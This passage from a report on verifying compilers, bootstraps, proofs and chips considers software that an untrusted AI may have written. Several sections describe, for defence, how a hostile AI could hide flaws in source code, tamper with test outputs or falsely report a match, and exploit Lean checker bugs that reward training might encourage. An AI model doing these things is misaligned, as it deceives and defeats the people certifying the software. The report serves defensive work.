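Like an extra rebuilder, a second compiler adds little protection if whoever corrupted the first could have corrupted it too. Separately written programs also may not fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran all the programs on one million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some parts of the problem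 were probably harder, so different people made mistakes in the same places.

Wheeler argues that DDC needs much less than full independence. Knight and Leveson asked whether programs would fail together on any of a million inputs, but in DDC the compilers only have to process s_P and s_A. Also, while two teams might misread the same rule, they are extremely unlikely to write the same trusting-trust attack by accident, because it has to recognise particular programs, change them and copy itself into new compilers.

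Wheeler concedes one exception, in which both compilers happen to mistranslate the source code in the same way, so stage2 and c_A match and DDC misses the error. But this would be an ordinary bug, and DDC is meant to detect deliberate attacks.

This reply deals well with accidents. If both compilers were deliberately corrupted, Wheeler relies on the tester having good reason to trust c_T. An attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can repeat the test with several. Wheeler points out that the attacker then has to corrupt all of them, because the defender needs only one sound compiler. The argument is weaker if the same author worked on every available compiler.

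AI models make such overlap more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

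These studies measured unintentional mistakes on test questions, so they don't show that two models would sabotage a compiler in the same way. But they are evidence against assuming that compilers are independent just because different companies' models wrote them.

### A compiler written by Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that 16 agents running its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written in about two weeks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the compiler is 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

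One of the main practical obstacles to DDC is the shortage of second compilers. Wheeler had suggested writing a new one from scratch if necessary, and AI has made that much cheaper. The Claude compiler's programs ran more slowly than GCC's, but speed doesn't matter in a trusted compiler. A bigger limitation is that it compiles only C. GCC is now written in C++, so the Claude compiler couldn't serve as c_T for a current version of GCC, though it might for a compiler written in C, such as TinyCC.

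The compiler was less independent of GCC than its separate source code suggests. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, Carlini had them compile most of its files with GCC and the rest with their own compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files their compiler had handled. The finished compiler still called GCC for a small part of the kernel on ordinary PCs, and Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker in the demonstration. The agents had no internet access, but the model had learned from existing compilers during training. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, concludes that it "effectively translated large swaths" of GCC and LLVM into the Rust language. Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, so he would presumably recognise its design.

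Wheeler recommends a trusted compiler that shares little or no code, and ideally no ancestor, with the compiler under test. The Claude compiler doesn't clearly meet that standard, because a model wrote it after learning from GCC. It wouldn't necessarily reproduce a hidden corruption in GCC's binary, though, since the agents used GCC to locate their own bugs, which is different from copying its machine instructions.

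If the AI is untrusted but wrote only c_T, a match would still be good evidence. For the match to be misleading, c_T would have to reproduce a corruption that someone else had already hidden in c_A, so the AI would need to know about it. A hostile c_T could more easily cause a mismatch, which would waste the certifier's time but wouldn't get a corrupt compiler approved. If the AI influenced only c_A, the certifier is in the situation DDC was designed for.

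If the AI wrote or shaped both compilers, several assumptions of the first proof are in doubt:

- **c_T translates s_P accurately.** The certifier can no longer argue that an attacker wouldn't have known which compiler to corrupt, because the same AI had access to both.
- **s_P gives a compiler that translates s_A accurately.** This depends on people having reviewed s_P. If an AI wrote s_P, or advised its programmers, the reviewers have to find anything it deliberately disguised.
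- **stage1 and stage2 are what the two compilations produced.** If an AI agent ran the test or had access to the machine, it could have replaced either file, or reported a match that never happened.

The assumption that the parent compiler is deterministic is less of a problem, because the certifier can run the compiler several times and compare the results. If the assumption is false, the likely result is again a mismatch.

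Wheeler lists several ways to make c_T more diverse, such as running it on a different type of computer or rewriting s_P in an equivalent form before compiling it. The most relevant one here is to use an old compiler. A compiler is unlikely to contain an attack on another compiler that didn't exist when it was made, and one made before capable AI existed can't contain an AI's work. The certifier would need good evidence of the compiler's date, and Wheeler advises using protected original copies and comparing several kept by different people.

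However, an old compiler may not be able to compile new source code. Compiler developers could help by writing their compilers with only simple, standard language features, so that more compilers can serve as c_T. Wheeler also suggests writing a small compiler just for this purpose. It would need few features and no optimisation, so people could check it much more thoroughly than GCC and might even be able to prove it correct.

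## Building a system up from a few hundred bytes

DDC tests an existing compiler. Developers can also build a new compiler without relying on an old one. They start from a program small enough for a person to read in full and use it to build slightly larger tools from source, until they have a modern compiler and then a whole operating system.

### What a distribution starts from

A Linux distribution needs a compiler, a linker and a C library to build its packages, but these are packages too. Its developers therefore start from a set of ready-made binaries, called the bootstrap seed. The version of NixOS examined in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* has a seed of about twenty programs, including a C compiler, the C library, a shell (the program that runs typed commands), and utilities for copying, unpacking and patching files.

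GNU Guix used to start from a similar set of binaries, totaling about 250 MB. GNU's *Stage0* compares this to 250,000 pages full of numbers. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of the Guix manual, says that even inspecting these binaries is "next to impossible".

The distribution's own compiler descends from the one in the seed. If the calculator's programmer uses that compiler, a corrupt seed could affect every rebuild of the calculator in the same way.

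Guix's developers reduced their seed in three steps. They first replaced GCC, its companion tools and the C library with much smaller programs, which they say removed about 120 MB. Next they replaced the shell and utilities with versions written in Scheme, a simple programming language, which left about 60 MB. In 2023 they connected their whole collection of more than 22,000 packages to a seed of 357 bytes.

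That figure leaves out one binary, a prebuilt copy of Guile (a program that runs Scheme code), which Guix still uses for the first build steps. This copy is about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. Guix's developers list removing it among their next tasks.

### From digits to GCC

Jeremiah Orians wrote the 357-byte program, called hex0. It reads a text file of two-digit hexadecimal numbers and writes out the bytes they stand for, ignoring any comments. A program in the hex0 language is therefore a binary typed out by hand, with an explanation beside each instruction.

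This is tedious, and each of the next few tools takes over some of the work. The documentation of live-bootstrap, a related project, shows the same instruction, a jump to another part of the program, written in each language. In hex0 it is "74 14". The 74 means "jump if equal", and the 14 is the distance, 20 bytes in decimal, which the programmer has to count. In hex1 the programmer marks the destination with a single letter and the tool counts the bytes. In hex2 the mark can be a full name, such as "loop_options_done". In M0 the instruction also has a name, "je", so the programmer doesn't have to look up its number.

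Each program in the table below helps to build the next:

| Program | What it does | Written in |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 (357 bytes) | Turns pairs of digits into bytes | hex0 |
| hex1 | Also works out distances to one-letter labels | hex0 |
| hex2 | Accepts labels of any length | hex1 |
| M0 | Accepts names for instructions | hex2 |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language | M0 |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C | C |
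| Mes 0.24.2 (about 5,000 lines) | Runs Scheme programs, including a C compiler called MesCC | C |
| TinyCC 0.9.27 | Compiles most standard C | C |
| GCC 2.95.3 | Compiles C, and is simple enough for TinyCC to build | C |
| GCC 4.9.4 | Compiles C and C++, which current versions of GCC require | C and C++ |

The bootstrap uses old software, such as GCC 2.95.3 from 2001, because newer versions are harder to build from nothing. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 in 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018.

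The old versions are useful to a certifier who wants software from before capable AI, but developers still update the tools used early in the chain. Guix's chain needs a version of Mes released after the first AI coding assistants, and it applies recent patches to TinyCC. A certifier with a strict cut-off date would have to find out who wrote these parts and how.

### Who can check the seed

Anyone can check that the seed matches its source code, because the source contains the same 714 digits in the same order. Guix's manual gives a short command for this, which uses one standard tool to delete the comments and another to turn the digits into bytes. A careful person could also compare printouts of the two.

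People who distrust the standard tools can use others. In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, Frans Faase describes generating a replacement for hex0 in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands, which few attackers would have prepared for. The replacement turned hex0's source into a file identical to hex0.

Confirming that the instructions match their comments takes more skill. The reviewer has to understand machine code or look up each instruction in the processor's handbook, but there are only a few hundred bytes to check.

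The seed has shrunk since 2023. According to stage0-posix's *Releases*, hex0 for 32-bit PCs went from 357 bytes to 256, then 190 and then 181. Outside Guix, the chain usually also needs a second seed, a shell that runs a list of commands and is now 632 bytes. These savings barely reduce the total work of a review, since the reviewer also has to read thousands of lines of source code for Mes and the compilers above it.

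### Starting without an operating system

Guix's bootstrap runs on a computer already running Linux. A corrupt kernel could interfere with any step, since every program depends on it to read and write files. On 32-bit PCs, the live-bootstrap project has largely removed the need for an existing kernel.

The process begins with a tiny program that the computer loads straight from disk, which compiles a simple kernel from hex0 source and starts it. This kernel runs the early tools up to TinyCC, which builds Fiwix, a kernel like Linux but much simpler. Fiwix runs the build until GCC has compiled Linux 4.14, and Linux runs the rest. According to *stage0 posix*, this solves the problem "up to the firmware level".

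The developers are also stricter about what counts as source code. Many source packages include program-generated files, such as set-up scripts, which can be nearly as hard to review as a binary. The project therefore bans generated set-up scripts and parsers, and live-bootstrap's developers criticise Guix for using many files that people can't audit.

This rule makes the build much longer. Perl's source code comes with files that Perl itself generated, so the project starts with the earliest version of Perl 5, which has the fewest of these files, and works up through six more versions. For Python, the project builds eight versions, from 2.0.1 to 3.11.1.

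The process still needs another computer to prepare the disk with all the source files, and the developers call this "a currently unsolved problem". A user can check the files against published hashes, but only with a computer that reports the hashes correctly.

Other developers give up some of this strictness for speed. In June 2026, a developer of the package manager Spack announced shpack in a chat recorded in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026). Shpack builds GCC 4.7 from the tiny seeds in two and a half minutes on 64-bit PCs and ARM processors, but it needs a running Linux kernel and includes a few generated files. One participant objected that calling the result a bootstrapped Linux environment was misleading, since only live-bootstrap on 32-bit PCs could start without a kernel.

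### Starting from a shell, and other languages

Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (announced in January 2026), starts instead from a shell that follows the POSIX standard. Nearly every Linux computer and Mac already has such a shell, and the toolchain requires no other ready-made binary.

The main tool, pnut, compiles C into a shell script that people can read. It is written in C and can compile itself, so its developers can distribute the compiler as a script. The bootstrap described by Pnut's developers has four steps:

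1. The script compiles a second, more capable compiler into another shell script.
2. That script compiles the second compiler again, this time into an ordinary binary, which is much faster.
3. The binary builds a few basic utilities.
4. It then compiles TinyCC, which recompiles itself several times and can go on to build GCC.

The script can include the original C code as comments. A reader can extract the C code, compile it with the script and check that the output is the same script. The script takes much longer to read than hex0, but it replaces many of the steps between hex0 and TinyCC.

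The shell is much harder to audit than the script. The bash binary in NixOS is about 1.3 MB, thousands of times the size of hex0. To address this, Pnut can be run with any of several shells, including bash, dash, ksh and zsh, and the result should be the same. NLnet's *Pnut*, a funder's description of the project, presents this as using DDC instead of a small seed that people can audit. Comparing their results would be a weaker check if the same compiler had built all the shells, as is likely on a typical Linux system.

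In February Huberdeau (2026) confirmed by email that pnut could build TinyCC, but was still packaging the steps so that others could reproduce the result. Those steps were for 32-bit Linux on PCs. NLnet's *Pnut everywhere* says the project has also shown that bootstrapping GCC with pnut is viable.

A C compiler isn't enough to build every program. The OCaml compiler, for example, is written in OCaml, so building it takes an existing OCaml compiler. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer dealt with this in Camlboot, published in 2022. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* describes Camlboot as building the OCaml tools by stacking simple implementations on top of each other, then checking the result with diverse compilation. If the calculator were written in OCaml, a certifier would need both this path and one for C.

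### Distributions that have adopted a full-source bootstrap

Guix was the first Linux distribution with a full-source bootstrap, according to *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*. The 2023 version of the bootstrap covered only 32-bit and 64-bit PCs. Extending it to RISC-V, a newer processor family, was difficult because GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support RISC-V. The first GCC version that does needs C++, so a developer had to add RISC-V support to the older GCC 4.6.5.

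NixOS followed in January 2026, when its developers merged a similar bootstrap into their main package collection. In NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a public chat, one of them confirmed that the old seed archives were gone on the affected platforms and said that Rust and Go no longer needed binary seeds. The change didn't cover every processor, since Nixpkgs lists a new RISC-V seed archive from 24 February.

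Debian has made much more progress on reproducible builds than on building a system up from a few hundred bytes. In the exchange with Huberdeau, Simon Josefsson was looking into packaging pnut for Debian and suggested that it might later become part of a bootstrap build, but Debian had not adopted this as a plan.

### Tools that every rebuilder shares

In July 2026, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* showed that a tampered build tool other than a compiler can pass both reproducible-build checks and DDC if every rebuild uses it.

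This means that if a seed contains twenty ready-made programs, a certifier must explain why each of them is trustworthy, not just the compiler. Confirmations from more rebuilders add nothing if those rebuilders start from the same twenty programs. A full-source bootstrap reduces the seed to hex0 and perhaps a tiny shell, and developers build every later tool from source that someone can read.

A small seed doesn't help if something else, such as the kernel, is corrupt on every machine. Comparing results from different starting points can address this. In the June discussion of shpack, one participant suggested running the full bootstrap, kernel included, on one machine and publishing the hashes. Others could then run the quicker version on an ordinary Linux system. If their hashes matched, an attacker could have succeeded only by corrupting both routes in the same way. The GNU Mes test similarly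 compared three distributions, although all three used GCC.

Such comparisons need several working routes to the same binary. At present most routes depend on the same few programs, particularly TinyCC and old versions of GCC. If the source code of one of these programs contains a hidden flaw, all the routes will reproduce it and the hashes will still match.

### What still has to be trusted

After NixOS adopted its new bootstrap, a developer listed four things it still didn't build from source: the processor and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that carries out Nix's build instructions, and the tiny seed. The developer added that live-bootstrap could provide the kernel and that program. *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* presents a way to do this.

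The firmware is harder to replace because it runs before anything on the disk. In *Practicalities*, part of a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, anton (2024) suggested using coreboot, a free replacement for a PC's start-up firmware. But coreboot works only on some machines, and even with it, modern PCs need some proprietary firmware. The chips are a layer below the firmware, and the developers of stage0-posix are looking for hardware designers to continue the work "all the way down to transistors".

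The source code also has to be trustworthy. A full-source bootstrap can rule out the influence of an AI that tampered with an old compiler binary, because the bootstrap doesn't use that binary. But if the AI hid a flaw in the source code of the calculator or of GCC, the bootstrap will carry the flaw into the compiled program. Drexel and colleagues argue that reproducible and bootstrappable builds can effectively eliminate compromises in the build process, but only when combined with independent, exhaustive and periodic audits of the source code. For a real stack, those audits could cover hundreds of millions of lines.

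## Code review and machine-checked proof

Reproducible builds, DDC and bootstrapping can't detect a deliberate flaw in source code. A certifier needs either a reviewer who finds the flaw by reading the code or a proof that the program behaves correctly.

### Flaws that look like mistakes

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in C. A program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a record, reads the record's length from its input, and copies that many bytes into the space without checking that the length is 64 or less. If the input gives a length of 65,535, the program overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can often use such flaws to take over a program. The repair is a single line that rejects records longer than 64 bytes.

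A programmer who forgot that check would write the same code as one who left it out on purpose. Investigators could tell that the xz backdoor was deliberate because it contained disguised instructions, but a missing check could be a mistake.

A deliberate flaw can also hide among many innocent mistakes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the 392 million lines that Cesarano and Monperrus measured would contain roughly 400,000 to 1.2 million bugs, though most bugs don't affect security. A certifier who treats all security flaws alike doesn't need to determine intent, but does need to find every such flaw.

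### What reviewers and tools find

Human reviewers seldom discuss security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis in which less than 1% of 430,000 review comments from open-source projects concerned security defects. *SeRe* (2026) cites a similar share for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. These figures don't show how many flaws the reviewers missed, since the share would also be low if the code had few flaws. But *SeRe* also cites evidence that reviewers often miss some common types of flaw, such as those that let a user's input run as a database command.

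*SeRe* also summarises a study of 3,126 open-source projects, in which projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers made little difference. This is a reason to be cautious about SLSA's highest source grade, which requires two people to agree to each change but can't measure how carefully they read it.

Automated tools have different problems. One study in *SeRe* found that combining several conventional scanners caught more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. Nong and colleagues surveyed 1,522 papers and report that detectors trained on examples of flawed code lose more than half their accuracy on real software. One reason is that up to 68% of the test examples in such studies nearly duplicate training examples.

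AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) found GitHub's AI reviewer ineffective against a wide range of known flaws, and its comments changed when the researchers repeated a review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%.

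That percentage shows that false alarms were rare among the reports the firms checked, but not how many flaws the model missed. Repairs are also far behind disclosures. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%.

AI coding agents also introduce flaws when no attacker is involved. Nong and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.3% to 6.0% of the agents' patches that worked correctly contained a vulnerability, so a program can pass its functional tests and still be insecure.

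A certifier can use even an untrusted AI to look for flaws. If the AI reports the missing length check, it can supply an input with a declared length of 65,535 bytes, and the certifier can run that input and watch the program write past the end of the space. The certifier doesn't have to trust the AI to accept that result. But if the AI reports finding no flaws, the certifier has no such test to run and can't tell whether the AI missed a flaw or concealed one. A machine-checked proof is a way to make that kind of report checkable.

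### How a machine-checked proof works

A machine-checked proof involves a specification, a program, the proof itself and a checker. Suppose the calculator has a key for the median, the middle value of a list, and must first put the list in order. The specification might say that for every list L:

1. Each number in sort(L) is less than or equal to the next.
2. Every number occurs as many times in sort(L) as in L.

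The program builds a sorted list by inserting one number at a time. It places each new number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. To sort 2, 1, 3, it starts with 2, puts 1 in front of it, and puts 3 at the end.

The proof uses induction. It shows that the program is right for an empty list, and that if it is right for lists of one length, it is also right for lists one number longer. An empty list is already in order and has nothing missing. When the program inserts a number x into a sorted list, every number before x is smaller and every number after it is at least as large, so the list stays in order. The insertion adds x once and removes nothing, so the counts are also right.

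Lean, a widely used system for such proofs, lets a person or an AI write these steps as short commands. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns the commands into a complete derivation, which a small part of Lean checks against fixed logical rules. Lean's developers call this part the kernel, but this report calls it the checker to avoid confusion with an operating system's kernel. The rest of Lean is large and complicated, but users don't have to trust it to get proofs right. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that the checker will reject an invalid proof constructed by a faulty tool.

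Suppose a hostile AI writes both a program and its proof, and makes the program drop a number whenever a list has exactly 1,000 entries. Tests on shorter lists would all pass, and a reviewer might overlook the extra condition. But the proof has to show that the program never drops a number. Since that is false, no sequence of valid steps can prove it, and a sound checker will reject every attempt, however clever the AI is.

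In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a supplier delivers a program with a proof that it has a specific safety property, such as never reading outside an array. The recipient checks the proof, so they don't need to trust the supplier. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) notes that such a proof covers only the stated property, so it doesn't rule out other malicious behaviour.

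### What a weak specification lets through

The table shows how four programs would do against three versions of the sorting specification.

| Program | Output is in order | Also contains the same values as the input | Also contains each value the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sorts, but removes duplicates | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sorts correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
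| Sorts correctly, but pauses if the list contains a certain number | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An empty list counts as sorted, so the first program meets the weakest specification. The second program turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which changes the median from 3 to 2. The last program meets every version of the specification because none of them covers running time. Someone who can time the calculator's response could learn whether the list contains that number. This kind of leak is called a side channel.

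A specification can also be true of every program, so that proving it shows nothing about a particular one. For example, "If a list has fewer than zero entries, the program sorts it" is true of every program because no such list exists. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) proves that several programs for graphics processors are correct. To guard against empty specifications, it also proves, for each version of a program, that at least one concrete run meets the theorem's assumptions.

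The checker can't detect a specification that is valid but wrong. The seL4 project, which has one of the largest proofs about software, warns that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so people still have to read the specification. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to help write Lean proofs of existing theorems. They let Lean check the individual steps and reviewed whether each formal statement matched the original.

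### seL4, down to the binary

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Its developers finished the first proof on 29 July 2009. The proof shows that the C code does what its specification says and nothing more, which rules out a backdoor that the specification doesn't allow.

According to Heiser, the first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design, programming and new research tools.

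A proof about C code normally leaves the compiler in the trusted computing base. seL4's developers avoid this with translation validation, in which separate tools prove that the finished binary has the same meaning as the C code in the main proof. Because the tools check the compiler's output, they would expose a compiler whose own binary doesn't match its source. Unlike DDC, the method needs no second compiler. If it fails, however, the cause may be a limitation of the tools rather than an error in the binary.

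The binary proof applies only to certain versions of seL4. *Verified Configurations* lists it for one board with a 32-bit Arm processor, although the seL4 project elsewhere also claims it for 64-bit RISC-V. According to Heiser, the proofs cover only configurations that use a single processor core.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually explicit about the rest. The proofs take for granted:

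- about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, and a similar amount for other processors
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the hardware, including correct handling of its caches
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor
- part of the argument about how the kernel uses its own memory, where people had to identify the necessary conditions by hand

The proof that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another also does not cover timing, so it would not rule out a leak like the pause in the sorting program.

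### CompCert and CakeML

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source allows. In 2009 its creator, Xavier Leroy, reported that the work took 42,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq and about three person-years. The proof stops at assembly code, so the assembler and linker that turn that code into an executable remain in the trusted computing base.

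Testing supports the proof. seL4 quotes a study that used about six years of processor time to look for C programs that compilers would translate wrongly. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the study found no such errors.

But CompCert itself has to be compiled. Its developers extract an OCaml program from the Coq files and build it with an ordinary OCaml compiler. Silva and Pereira point out that CompCert's guarantees no longer hold if the resulting binary is corrupt. The proof covers CompCert's algorithm but not that binary, so a trusting-trust attack on the OCaml compiler could bypass it.

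CakeML, first published in 2014, closes this gap. It is a compiler for a large part of the language Standard ML, and its developers proved it correct down to machine code in the proof assistant HOL4. They then ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, without using any other compiler. This produced a compiler binary and a theorem that the binary implements the compiler correctly.

CakeML's theorem holds only if the processor follows its formal description and the small routines for input and output work. It also allows a program to stop early when memory runs out. HOL4 is a program that runs on an ordinary computer, so a corrupt copy could in principle accept a false theorem. The certifier has to trust HOL4's small logical core instead of a whole compiler.

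### Proofs written by AI

Proof has so far covered only a tiny part of a real stack. At the rate of seL4's first proof, verifying the 392 million lines that Cesarano and Monperrus measured would take about half a million person-years. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so large programs would take even more work unless their developers could divide them into independent parts.

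AI is reducing the work needed to write machine-checked proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by Claude and 13 million lines long. A reader can trust the result without reading the whole proof. They only have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

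Specifications for software are usually much longer. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* covers 454 instructions with 34,034 lines of proof, or about 75 lines per instruction. The checker verifies those lines, but the result also depends on 2,629 lines of definitions that describe how the instructions behave, nearly six times as many lines as there are instructions. Other proofs can reuse the definitions, but people have to check them against the processor maker's documentation at least once.

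### Bugs in the checkers

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including "this calculator has no flaws", so one such bug could make any certificate worthless. Several were found in Lean in the summer of 2026, many with the help of AI.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It had been produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they published a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

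The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written by another programmer in a different language. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. An updated nanoda would have rejected it, so Lean (2026) advises anyone checking a possibly malicious proof to keep both programs current. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of Lean's design. A second checker helps less if it has the same bugs as the first, as with the compilers in DDC.

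In September, Lean's developers closed three more ways to prove a contradiction (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after using the company's internal models. nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of them. Lean's developers say all three require deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. The flaws therefore matter to a certifier whose proofs come from an untrusted AI.

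Other bugs lay outside the checker. Some Lean proofs save time by running compiled code and accepting its answer, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits found a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition, and used the mismatch to get Lean to accept a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's report of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on compiled code, so a careful user could have rejected the proof.

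*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an earlier bug that let an unfinished proof pass as complete. At least three of the proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had relied on that bug. The Lean community has since released a tool, comparator, which accepts only a conservative set of assumptions. But comparator would not have stopped Kumar's false disproof, which depended on a bug in the checker that comparator relied on.

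*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes that checking AI-written proofs by machine merely moves the point of trust to complicated software. It also says that the reader has to trust the language model's reasoning, which is wrong, because the checker examines the finished proof, however the model found it. The point about software is better, but a checker is far smaller than most programs it can help verify, and any number of people can examine it, write their own or prove one correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a verified checker that runs on CakeML.

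In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two Lean users bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and go undetected through at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Max predicts that one will, because AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards cheating that Lean fails to catch. Thomas also expects more bugs, but thinks experts would find the flaw sooner, because an exploit needs unusual code and Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof in many ways.

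Even a perfect checker depends on its logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that the logic only has to be consistent, meaning free of contradictions, when the claim is that a program never does some particular thing. Suppose the logic proved that the calculator never shows a wrong sum, but the calculator did show one on some input. That run would have a finite number of steps, so the logic could also prove, step by step, that the wrong sum appears, and would contradict itself. A logic strong enough for this work can't prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have used such logics for decades without finding a contradiction, and the bugs in Lean were programming errors.

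### Whether proof can replace provenance

If a checker accepts the proof for the sorting program, a certifier does not need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the program. The seL4 project offers the best evidence that this works in practice. It reports no functional errors in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. In that time, its developers found small defects in every type of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code.

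More bugs have turned up recently in code that proofs don't cover. In July 2026 seL4 (2026) fixed a possible crash in code that manages processor caches, which the proofs assume is correct. According to seL4, the next major release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic had reported some of the problems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fault in a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and traces it to Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof didn't cover.

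A certifier therefore still needs provenance records for the specification, the checker and any unproved code. The specification's provenance is the hardest to establish, because an AI may have advised the people who wrote it. Developers can test a specification by proving further properties of it, as seL4's developers did for secrecy and protection against tampering. But Heiser notes that no proof can show that a specification has every property its users expect, since those expectations are informal.

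Proof also doesn't establish strict non-interference. It only limits an AI's influence to choices the specification leaves open, such as which of the two rounding rules the program uses. That limit would be enough for many buyers, provided the specification covers everything they care about, including how long the program takes to run.

All of these proofs also assume an idealised processor. seL4's binary proof uses formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, but Heiser cautions that nothing guarantees a real chip follows them. If the hardware is faulty or someone has tampered with it, a correct binary can still do the wrong thing.

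## Chips and hardware designs

A processor also starts as source code, which engineers write in a hardware description language (HDL). A series of programs turns this code into the shapes that a factory forms in silicon. A certifier can check most of these steps by comparing files, but checking the last step requires comparing a file with a physical chip that may contain billions of parts.

### From text to silicon

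Suppose the calculator runs on a small processor with a circuit for adding. The designers describe the circuit in Verilog, a common HDL, with a line such as "sum = a + b". A synthesis program turns this into a netlist, which lists logic cells and the connections between them. A logic cell is a ready-made circuit of a few transistors that performs one simple operation, such as outputting 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Another program places each cell on the chip and draws the wires, producing the layout, a file with the shapes on every layer of the chip. Mask makers turn the layout into masks, the stencils that the factory uses to print each layer with light.

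| Step | Result | What a certifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the design | HDL text | A specification |
| Synthesis | Netlist | The HDL text, by equivalence checking |
| Placing cells and drawing wires | Layout | The netlist, which software can reconstruct from the shapes |
| Mask making | Masks | The layout, allowing for the factory's corrections |
| Manufacture | Chip | The layout, by taking images of the chip |

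*Toward a Trustable, Self-Hosting Computer System* (Somlo, 2020) describes three ways to attack a chip. A malicious factory could alter the masks, a corrupt design tool could add something that isn't in the HDL source, or the source itself could be faulty, by accident or on purpose. An AI that helps design a chip most directly influences the source and the tools, but most research on inspecting chips is about the factory.

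### AI in chip design

In May 2025 Google announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit to remove some unnecessary bits. After verifying that the circuit still worked, Google put the change into the design of an upcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve therefore wrote part of the design directly, though a very small part. Google has also used AI since 2020 to arrange blocks of circuitry in the layouts of its AI chips.

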